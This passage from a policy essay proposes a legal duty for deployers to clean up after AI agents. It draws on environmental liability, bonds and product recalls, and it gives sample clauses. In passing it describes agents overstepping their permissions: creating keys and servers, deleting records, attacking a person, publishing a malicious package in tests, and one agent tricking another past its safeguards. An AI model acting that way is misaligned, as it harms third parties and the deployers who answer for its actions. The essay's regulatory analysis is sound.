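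Strict liability would spare the government from proving why a model did something, which is often impossible to prove. But it can also make people liable who had little to do with the damage. Congress has had to add exemptions for lenders, recyclers and anyone who sent less than 110 gallons of liquid waste to a site. It also had to protect clean-up contractors, who feared becoming liable for the sites they were hired to clean. A consultant asked to delete an unknown server that an agent had left running might hesitate for the same reason.

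When no responsible party can be found or can pay for a site's clean-up, the fund covers the cost. Most of the fund's money originally came from taxes on industry. These taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress relied more on general tax revenue until it partly restored them, starting in 2021. Clean-up is slow even with a fund. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA has placed more than 1,600 sites on its priority list and removed more than 300 of them after they met their long-term goals.

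There was a similar gap when MJ Rathbun, an agent with an anonymous operator, attacked Scott Shambaugh. No fund existed to pay for correcting the record, so Shambaugh did much of the work himself.

### Planning and paying for closure in advance

Superfund mostly deals with damage that nobody planned for. The rules for working hazardous waste sites are meant to prevent such cases by requiring a clean-up plan before the site opens. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Closure and Post-Closure* requires an owner to submit a written closure plan with the permit application. The plan must explain how to close the site at any point in its working life, estimate the most waste the site will ever hold, and describe how to decontaminate equipment and soil.

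Once the last waste arrives, the owner normally has 90 days to treat, remove or dispose of the waste and 180 days to finish closing the site. The owner and a qualified engineer then certify that the work followed the plan. If waste remains, the owner must monitor and maintain the site for 30 years, although the regulator can shorten or extend this period. A permanent notice on the property deed warns future buyers.

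The deadlines also apply when the authorities revoke a permit or order a site to close. This is probably the closest legal parallel to halting an agent, because the order to stop triggers a clean-up that somebody has already planned. The counterpart to the deed notice would be a lasting record of any leaked file or old package version that the shop can't remove, to warn an engineer who takes over the system years later.

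A closure plan is harder to write for an agent than for a landfill. A landfill's owner can estimate how much waste will arrive, and a deployer can limit how many servers or keys an agent may create, but nobody can list in advance what the agent will write to suppliers. The waste rules also require an owner to request approval at least 60 days before changing the site in a way that affects the plan. A deployer that changes its agent's tools every week could not give that much notice.

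The owner must also show that enough money will be available. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 264.142 Cost estimate for closure* bases the estimate on the point in the site's life when closing it would cost the most. The Code's parallel rule for sites awaiting a full permit, *§ 265.142 Cost estimate for closure*, requires the owner to assume that an unrelated company will do the work. For monitoring, the owner multiplies the annual cost by the number of years, so 30 years at $20,000 a year would require $600,000 before adjustments for inflation.

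Both assumptions would raise the shop's estimate. Suppose its agent normally runs six servers but has permission to run 60, and an outside firm would charge $150 to trace and remove each one. The shop would have to plan for $9,000 instead of $900. The higher figure seems right, because an agent that misbehaves may well reach its limit.

Owners can provide the money in several ways, including trust funds and insurance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial assurance for closure*, a company can instead pass a financial test. An investment-grade credit rating meets one of the test's conditions. This option avoids tying up a strong company's cash, but it sets no money aside, so the public could still have to pay if the company later collapsed.

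*Reclamation Performance Bonds*, a page by the federal mining regulator OSMRE, explains that a coal mining company must post a bond before it can get a permit, so that the regulator can restore the land if the company doesn't. The U.S. Code requires the bond amount to reflect how hard the land will be to restore, given factors such as its terrain and the prospects for replanting, and to be at least $10,000 for the whole area under a permit. The company adds bonds as the mine expands, and its liability continues after mining ends, for as long as it is responsible for the new vegetation.

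A bond works well for a mine because a regulator with enough money can hire someone else to move the earth. A contractor hired to clean up after the shop's agent would also need the tool log, working credentials and someone who could explain which servers the business depends on, and all of these might disappear if the deployer went bankrupt.

### A damaged wetland and a damaged database

Environmental law must also define repair for cases where the original condition can't be fully restored. The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), usually called the Environmental Liability Directive, divides the repair of water, protected species and habitats into three kinds.

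- Primary remediation returns the damaged resource to its baseline condition, or as close to it as possible.
- Complementary remediation provides a similar resource, perhaps at another site, to make up for whatever primary remediation can't restore.
- Compensatory remediation makes up for what people and nature lose while they wait for the repair to take effect.

Suppose a chemical spill kills ten hectares of protected wetland. The operator removes the chemical and replants, which eventually restores eight hectares, and creates two hectares of similar marsh nearby. If the living area grows steadily from zero to ten hectares over five years, the loss in the meantime is

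10 × 5 / 2 = 25 hectare-years

The operator could make up for this by improving one more hectare for 25 years, or five hectares for five years. The area may have to be larger if the authority gives less weight to benefits in the distant future.

Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 subscriber accounts from an online newspaper's database. Staff restore them at a steady rate over five days, so subscribers lose a total of 25,000 days of access.

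| Kind of remediation | Wetland | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Clean and replant, which restores 8 hectares | Restore 8,000 accounts from a backup |
| Complementary | Create 2 hectares of similar marsh nearby | Create 2,000 new accounts with equal subscriptions but no saved articles |
| Compensatory | Improve another hectare for 25 years | Extend subscriptions by 25,000 days in total |

The three kinds suit the database well, and the third is the easiest to forget. Staff may consider the job done once they have restored the accounts, even though some readers have paid for five days of newspapers they never received.

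The comparison is weaker for complementary remediation. One marsh may support much the same birds as another, but a reader's saved articles have no equivalent elsewhere, nor did the students' homework at DataTalks.Club. Individual losses also matter more. Crediting every reader with the average of 2.5 days would give too much to those whose accounts returned first and too little to those whose accounts returned last, so the newspaper should credit each reader with the days they lost.

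The directive would not cover the newspaper's readers, because it doesn't apply to private property or economic loss. Even for damage to a wetland, compensatory remediation under the directive means improving nature, not paying the public.

### Repair, replacement and refund in recalls

Recall law gives individual owners a remedy. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to repair a dangerous product, replace it or refund its price. US vehicle law requires manufacturers to remedy safety defects free of charge in one of the same three ways, though the manufacturer chooses which. The right to a free remedy generally ends 15 years after the vehicle's first sale.

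The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, gives the owner more choice. A company that recalls a product must normally offer at least two of the three remedies (repair, replacement and refund) at no cost, and any refund must be at least the price the consumer paid. The company must also directly contact every affected customer it can identify. Its recall notice must not use words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

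These duties are stronger than recall under the EU AI Act, which a provider can satisfy by disabling a system. But they cover the defective product, not the harm it did before the recall. If an unsafe heater burns down a house, the recall covers the heater, and the owner has to claim for the house under other law. Similarly, a duty to fix a defective agent would often not cover the effects that persist after it is halted.

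The side effects most like recalled products are those that consist of copies, such as a published package. Repair means installing a corrected version, and replacement means moving to a different package. A refund would help little if the package was free and its users have spent days changing their passwords.

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's recall rules, a company's recall strategy includes effectiveness checks, which verify that the businesses it supplied have received the recall notice and acted on it. Depending on the risk, the company may have to check all of them, 10%, 2% or none.

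A small sample can miss a lot. Suppose two of the shop's 35 suppliers ignored its correction and nobody knows which. If staff telephone four suppliers at random, slightly more than a tenth, the chance that they miss both is

(31 / 35) × (30 / 34) ≈ 0.78

With only 35 suppliers, the shop should call them all.

### How many owners respond

A recall's completion rate, the share of recalled products that the company has corrected, depends heavily on which products the company counts. In 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 65% of all recalled units, but only about 6% of those in consumers' hands.

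A recall can have a high completion rate even when most of the products already sold remain uncorrected. Suppose a company recalls 10,000 heaters, of which 6,300 are still in shops and warehouses and 3,700 have been sold. If it corrects all the unsold heaters but only 222 of the sold ones, it can report a completion rate of 65%, although 94% of the heaters in people's homes are as dangerous as before.

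Vehicle recalls have a much higher completion rate. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, put the average at about 65%, and nearly all of those vehicles already belonged to customers. Both this figure and the commission's are old, so current rates may differ. Registration probably explains part of the gap between cars and consumer products, since a carmaker can look up a car's present owner, while a heater company may not know who bought its heaters.

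Even when a recall notice arrives, the product may go unrepaired. The owner may think the danger is small, or may not want to lose a day's work for a repair. Parts may be unavailable. Owners often find it easier to throw away a cheap product than to claim the remedy, and the company can't count a discarded product as corrected. Carmakers can now fix some software defects by sending updates directly to cars, which avoids most of these problems.

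The people who installed the shop's package have similar reasons to do nothing: their programs still work, and an update might break them. The shop would also have to count machines that got the package indirectly. If it has identified nine of the 12 machines that installed the package, it has traced 75%. But if one of the other three is a mirror that supplied 40 more machines, the share is nine of 52, or about 17%.

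### Testing the analogy

Legal scholars have applied some of these ideas to digital harm. In *Data Pollution* (2019), Omri Ben-Shahar treats harmful uses of personal data as a kind of pollution and considers how environmental law's tools could control them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability and compulsory insurance for some AI risks. Both scholars mainly want to make companies more careful by charging them for the harm they cause. Whether environmental and recall law are good models for the clean-up itself depends on five premises.

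The damage must have an identifiable source. The European Union's directive states that liability doesn't suit widespread pollution that can't be traced to particular polluters. This requirement is often easier to meet for agents than for factories, because a good tool log can link a server to the exact call that created it, while a chemical in a river may have come from any of ten factories. The requirement is not met if the agent worked under a shared account or its operator is anonymous. It is also harder to meet when multiple agents contribute to the same result, as about 700 did at Hugging Face. Joint liability would settle who has to pay, but staff would still need to know which agent left what.

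Someone must also know the earlier state. The shop's old firewall rule is on record, so staff can restore it exactly, which is almost never possible with a wetland. Live data is harder to restore. The directive's baseline is the condition that would have existed without the damage, which may differ from the condition before it. The agent raised the kettle's price from $40 before a colleague applied a 10% discount, so the baseline is $36.

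Restoring the earlier state is sometimes the wrong goal. For contaminated land, the directive requires only that no significant risk to human health remains, given how people use the land. This is a better standard for security settings, since Hugging Face's old baseline included a shared account with far too much power. A deployer could reasonably restore data to its baseline but repair access only to an acceptable level of risk.

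Recalls depend on tracing the recipients. The shop knows all 35 suppliers it emailed, which puts it in a better position than most carmakers. It knows far less about who installed its package and almost nothing about who read a public post. Recall law uses public notice to reach people who can't be traced, but judging by the consumer completion rate, this often doesn't work.

The responsible party must be able to act. A polluter usually controls the site, and under Superfund the government can step in if the polluter won't do the work. The shop controls its own servers, but it may not enter a supplier's computers to delete a file. A bond or insurance policy could pay the supplier's costs, but it wouldn't give the shop permission to do the repair. An individual running an agent at home may have neither the money nor the skill, and no fund like Superfund's would cover the clean-up.

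Finally, the repair has to do less harm than leaving the damage alone. The directive requires authorities to consider natural recovery and the collateral damage each option might cause. Dredging a river, for example, can stir up poisons that had settled harmlessly in the mud. Similarly, restoring the shop's whole database would correct the agent's rows but erase 500 later orders. Authorities can also end the work once no significant risk remains, if reaching the baseline would cost far more than it is worth.

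Natural recovery is less common in software than in a marsh. The agent's session token expires by itself at 23:00, and a temporary file may disappear when its server restarts. But the access key that the agent created will still work in five years.

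## Writing a clean-up duty into a stop requirement

The access key will keep working for years partly because none of the stop rules now proposed would clearly require anyone to revoke it. A clean-up duty would, and researchers have described some tools that could support one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", which combines ways to undo an agent's actions with a channel for requesting that they be undone. For example, two people could agree that their bank will reverse a payment between their agents if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback as one of six ways to interrupt a running agent, but rollback is available only if the systems the agent acted on offer compensating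 actions.

Both works describe technology, and neither sets out a legal duty, so this section proposes its own drafting choices, levels of duty, sample wording and division of work. No bill or paper contains them in this form.

### Which agents and which events

A drafter first has to decide which agents to cover. A clean-up duty should cover any agent that can change live systems, spend money, issue credentials or contact people outside the organisation. An agent that only reads and summarises public web pages would be exempt. The cost and revenue thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act are a poor guide to how much clean-up an agent may need, because the shop's agent can rent the same servers however much its model cost.

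The duty is useless if nobody knows who runs the agent. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another House bill, would have NIST write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who operates each one and revoking its access at any time (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The office's summary lists no standard for undoing what an agent did. Sabin reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

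Chan and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a person or company without necessarily publishing the name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when somebody needs redress. Under this arrangement, Scott Shambaugh could have sent a demand to the anonymous operator whose agent attacked him.

The clean-up duty should begin when the deployer knows, or should know, that its agent has caused an unauthorised effect, or when an authority orders a stop. The halt itself is a poor trigger because people stop agents every day after ordinary work that they want to keep, and a deployer could avoid the duty by never stopping the agent. The duty should also cover tests that reach real systems, which the AI Kill Switch Act may exempt. The break-in at Hugging Face and the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published both began in tests.

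### Which effects and what preparation

What the duty covers will depend largely on the definition of "unauthorised". The shop gave its agent permission to deploy code, so its lawyers could argue that it had authorised the faulty release at 13:20. Permission to use a tool shouldn't count as approval of everything the agent does with it. An effect should count as authorised only if the agent's task called for it or a person approved it knowing what would happen. The definition should also cover the effects of sub-agents and programs that the agent started.

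A clean-up duty needs a limit because one effect can cause others. If an agent orders kettles, the supplier may order more from a factory, which then hires extra staff for a week. The deployer could be responsible for repairing effects that can be traced through records to the agent's own actions, and for paying for losses further down the chain only if they were foreseeable.

Before deployment, the deployer should set up a log that the agent can't alter, give the agent separate credentials, and prepare a compensating action, where one exists, for each tool that changes something. The deployer should also identify irreversible effects and test the recovery procedure, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends for agents that modify themselves.

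A law that required all this at once would be ahead of the technology. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, and fewer could undo an external effect such as a payment. Commercial products may do better. A drafter could reasonably require logs and separate credentials immediately, since ordinary software already has them, and allow another year or two for tested compensations.

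The deployer would have to stop the agent and, at the same time, save its logs, suspend its pending work and revoke its access. The law needs an exception for work whose suspension would endanger people, such as a job that keeps a hospital's records available.

### How much to restore and who checks it

A clean-up duty could require exact restoration under much the same conditions that make a call reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. If any of these is missing, the duty could instead require reasonable efforts to offset the effect.

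People may disagree about which tools belong on an official list of reversible tools, even though referring to such a list would make a law simpler. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry that sorts 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. One of them then reviewed a sample with an AI model's help and rated 148 tools. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others put the tool in a less recoverable class. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. The review was neither blind nor independent, so it doesn't show which labels are right. It suggests, though, that a law should state the conditions for recovery and require evidence for them.

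The last choice is who certifies the clean-up. A deployer could certify a small one inside its own systems, using staff who took no part in it. If the agent affected customers or other organisations, someone from outside the deployer should repeat the closing checks. Sabin describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. Those bodies could also inspect clean-ups, although that would take different skills.

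Outside certification can also be worthless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it hadn't certified. A certifier paid by the firms it inspects has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should repeat a random sample of its checks.

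### Sample wording for three levels

These choices can make the duty weak or demanding. The sample clauses below use placeholder time limits, and each level includes the duties of the level before it.

Level 1, stop and disclose:

> A deployer that knows or should know that its agent has caused an unauthorised effect must stop the agent from choosing further actions. The deployer must notify every affected person it can identify, without delay and within 72 hours at the latest, of what the agent did, when it did so and whom to contact.

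Level 2, stop, contain and list:

> As soon as it safely can, the deployer must also suspend the agent's pending work, hold its queued messages, stop any program or service the agent left running, revoke the agent's credentials and any it issued, and close any access the agent opened. Within 14 days, the deployer must list every persistent effect it can find, give the evidence for each, and name any system it could not check.

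Level 3, stop, contain, list and remediate:

> For each unauthorised effect, the deployer must restore the earlier state if it can do so without destroying later legitimate work. Otherwise, it must make reasonable efforts to offset the effect. It must pay the reasonable repair costs of affected people outside its organisation. It must not enter their systems without permission. It must record what remains, and someone who took no part in the clean-up must check the result.

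The table applies the three levels to the shop, assuming that staff hold the message queue at 14:05 under the second and third.

| What the agent left | Stop and disclose | Stop, contain and list | Stop, contain, list and remediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Still live | Earlier version running, but the change is still in the repository | Removed from both |
| Nightly job | Runs tonight | Suspended | Deleted |
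| Queued messages | All 400 sent by 14:20 | 100 sent and 300 held | The agent's 90 removed from the 300, and 210 customer orders released |
| Six servers | Cost $432 a day | Stopped, but storage still costs money | Deleted if nobody needs them |
| Session token | Works until 23:00 | Revoked | Revoked |
| Access key | Works indefinitely | Revoked | Revoked |
| Firewall rule | Open | Closed | Closed, and staff investigate who came in |
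| Software package | Still available | Withdrawn, but 12 machines have it | Nine machines traced and three unresolved |
| Database rows | Unchanged | Listed but unchanged | 1,560 restored, and staff decide on 240 |
| Emails to suppliers | Suppliers warned | Suppliers warned | 33 orders settled for $1,600 and two suppliers yet to reply |

At the first level, all ten effects remain after the halt, and only the suppliers are much better off. The second level stops eight of the effects from doing much more harm, mostly with steps that take minutes. But it leaves the wrong values in the database, and it creates a new problem because it doesn't require anyone to release the 210 genuine orders in the held queue. The third level deals with both problems, but some effects still remain, including the emails in suppliers' inboxes, the package on three unidentified machines, and any customer data that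 an intruder copied through the open firewall.

The second level is a reasonable minimum for every covered agent, because a deployer that can give an agent access to its live systems can also revoke a key. The third level should apply whenever an unauthorised effect reaches live records, customers or other organisations.

### Dividing the work by control

The sample clauses put the main duty on the deployer, but the deployer doesn't have everything the clean-up requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model's provider, the makers of the surrounding software, the deployer and the person who reviews the agent's actions. *Agents of Chaos* calls how to divide responsibility a central unresolved challenge.

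*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes making the agent's coordinating software responsible for "cleaning up any mess involving third parties". The software stands in for its designer, while the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service. In the shop's case, the clean-up would fall to the designer, a company that can't log in to the shop's database and has never dealt with its suppliers.

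*Delegation Rights* (2026) offers a better principle, assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. Under its allocation, an agent's provider would be responsible for failing to keep required logs or to respect a revocation. The table extends the principle to clean-up.

| Party | What it holds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Records of requests to the model, and control of inference on its own servers | Stop inference on request, preserve the records, and warn other customers if the model is at fault |
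| Agent's developer | The harness's code, and session logs if it hosts the agent | Supply a stop control, an export of the log and tested compensations, and fix faults in them |
| Deployer | The tool log, and access to its own systems and accounts | Contain, list and repair the effects, and notify others |
| Operator of the affected system | Its own records, and sole authority to change that system | Preserve evidence, answer notices, and make or permit the repair on fair terms |

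When one company fills several of these roles, it takes on the duties of each. In July 2026, OpenAI made the model, ran the agents and owned some of the damaged systems, so it would have been responsible for nearly all the work except Hugging Face's own repairs.

The deployer may need help with its share of the clean-up. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. This is a good reason to require the agent's developer to supply recovery tools in advance, since a small deployer can't write them during an emergency.

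Operators of affected systems have reasons to resist reversing an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues point out that online merchants would find demand harder to predict if agents' orders could be undone. They suggest that governments could step in where the benefits are large enough, as US law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. A supplier that has already shipped kettles to the shop has done nothing wrong, so it should be able to charge for the return, but it should still have to answer the shop's notice and preserve its records.

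The duty to act should also be separate from the question of who finally pays. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table that scores each party's responsibility for a harm from 0 to 1, based on the party's causal contribution. The method can still identify the parties when records are incomplete. But proving causation may take months. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains that one has to examine the model, the data, the governance and how they interacted.

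A supplier with a lorry full of unwanted kettles can't wait for that. The deployer should therefore repair the damage and pay first, then claim from anyone else at fault. If the shop spends $12,000, including $5,000 to reconstruct actions that a faulty harness failed to log, it could claim the $5,000 from the agent's developer. According to Bhargava, some companies already ask for kill-switch terms in contracts with AI vendors. They could ask for log access and help with recovery in the same clause.

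### Harmful and impossible repairs

A legal deadline might push deployers to use automatic rollback, which can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested rollback on small text files that an agent had edited. In eight cases, someone else had edited the file after the agent, and restoring the whole file erased that person's edit every time. A more careful method that merged the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to decide.

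A related test shows how such damage could pass an inspection. The agent had created a database table, and somebody later added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the row but left the database looking as it had before the agent acted, so an inspector who compared only those two states would approve the repair. These were artificial local tests, so they can't show how often this happens in a business. But they are a strong reason to include the words "without destroying later legitimate work" in the sample clause, and to make inspectors check both that the agent's changes are gone and that later legitimate work survives.

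Leaving a file alone does not repair it, since the agent's edit is still there. The law should allow more time when a person has to decide, and the deployer should name that person in its list.

Some deployers would breach a legal duty to restore everything, however hard they tried to comply. Even *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for making agents' actions reversible, acknowledges that it can't guarantee restoration for effects on outside systems. Requiring "reasonable efforts" instead would avoid this problem, but the standard is somewhat vague.

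A careless deployer could exploit that vagueness by keeping no backups and then claiming that restoration was impossible. Courts and regulators should therefore count what a firm did before deployment when they judge whether its effort was reasonable, so that it couldn't excuse itself by citing difficulties caused by skipping the required preparation. The shop would have a defence if it had saved the old prices and lost them in an unforeseeable fire, but not if it had never saved them.

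### Systems that the developer can't see

A developer could rightly object to any law that gives it the whole clean-up job, because it can't clean up a customer's systems without spying on them. Chan and colleagues note that even the company deploying an agent can't see what happens when that agent passes malicious instructions to somebody else's agent. Under the division by control, the developer only has to act on its own servers and hand over records it already has.

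Because those records may contain private data, the developer should have to preserve only the sessions that the deployer or a regulator identifies. If the developer never stores conversations, as some customers prefer, the deployer has to keep its own log from the start.

### Firms that can't pay

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security consider the burden on small businesses when it decides whom to cover. A clean-up duty should not exempt small firms altogether, because a supplier loses as much from a small shop's false order as from a large one's. Small firms could have longer deadlines and simpler certification, but they should still contain the damage and warn people.

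Insurance would spread the cost of repair. Suppose 1,000 small deployers each have a 2% chance per year of needing a $20,000 clean-up. The expected cost is $400 each per year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. These numbers are invented, and an insurer would have little experience to base real ones on.

Agents also share models, so many firms may need to claim at once. If a faulty update affected all 1,000 firms in the same week, the claims would total $20 million, against $400,000 in premiums. Small firms are particularly at risk of a shared failure. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the security executive Darren Guccione says they are likely to depend on the same frontier models, though he is discussing a shutdown, not a faulty update. Insurers would need a cap on claims, reinsurance or a public fund for such cases.

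Chan and colleagues also identify a moral hazard problem, which is that developers and users have less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes if somebody else pays to undo them. The paper suggests that rollback could depend on a premium, a deductible or a co-payment. An insurer could also refuse to cover an agent without a proper log, which might improve preparation faster than a regulator could.

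A bond protects victims even if the firm goes bankrupt, but it ties up cash that a small business may need. Bonds make the most sense for agents with broad access to other people's money or systems, while insurance is probably enough for a shop.

### Slower decisions to stop

The most serious objection is that a clean-up duty could make people hesitate to press stop. Suppose a clean-up would cost a firm *C* today. If the firm waits, the cost grows by *G*, but the firm pays only if someone else discovers the problem, which has a probability of *q*. Ignoring the firm's own losses, stopping now is cheaper only if

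*C* < *q* × (*C* + *G* + *F*)

where *F* is a fine for the delay. With *C* at $10,000, *G* at $5,000 and *q* at 0.2, waiting without a fine costs an average of $3,000, so a cynical manager would wait. A fine would have to exceed $35,000 to change that. It could ruin a small firm, and it would give a manager who had already waited a strong reason to stay silent.

Making a prompt halt cheaper works better. If an insurer pays 80% of the clean-up after a prompt halt and nothing after a deliberate delay, stopping now costs the firm $2,000, less than the $3,000 cost of delaying. This example needs no fine, although one would still help when discovery is less likely.

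The law could add some protection of its own:

> A halt made in good faith, or a list of effects prepared under this section, is not an admission of fault. No employer may penalise a person for halting an agent on reasonable suspicion.

The protection should not reduce what the firm owes to the people its agent harmed. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains some similar incentives. The department would have to consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure when setting penalties. A minor violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery, and nonpublic information in the company's reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Chan and colleagues also point to confidential reporting in aviation, which encourages people to report incidents that might embarrass them. Confidential reports to a regulator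 can't replace notices to suppliers, who need to know which order to cancel.

Too much protection could encourage needless halts. Gary Barlet, a security executive quoted by ITPro, warns that a kill switch could disrupt businesses and cause economic harm if someone triggers it too aggressively. The good-faith clause should therefore also protect partial stops, so an engineer who suspects a problem only with the agent's payments can block those and leave its customer service running.
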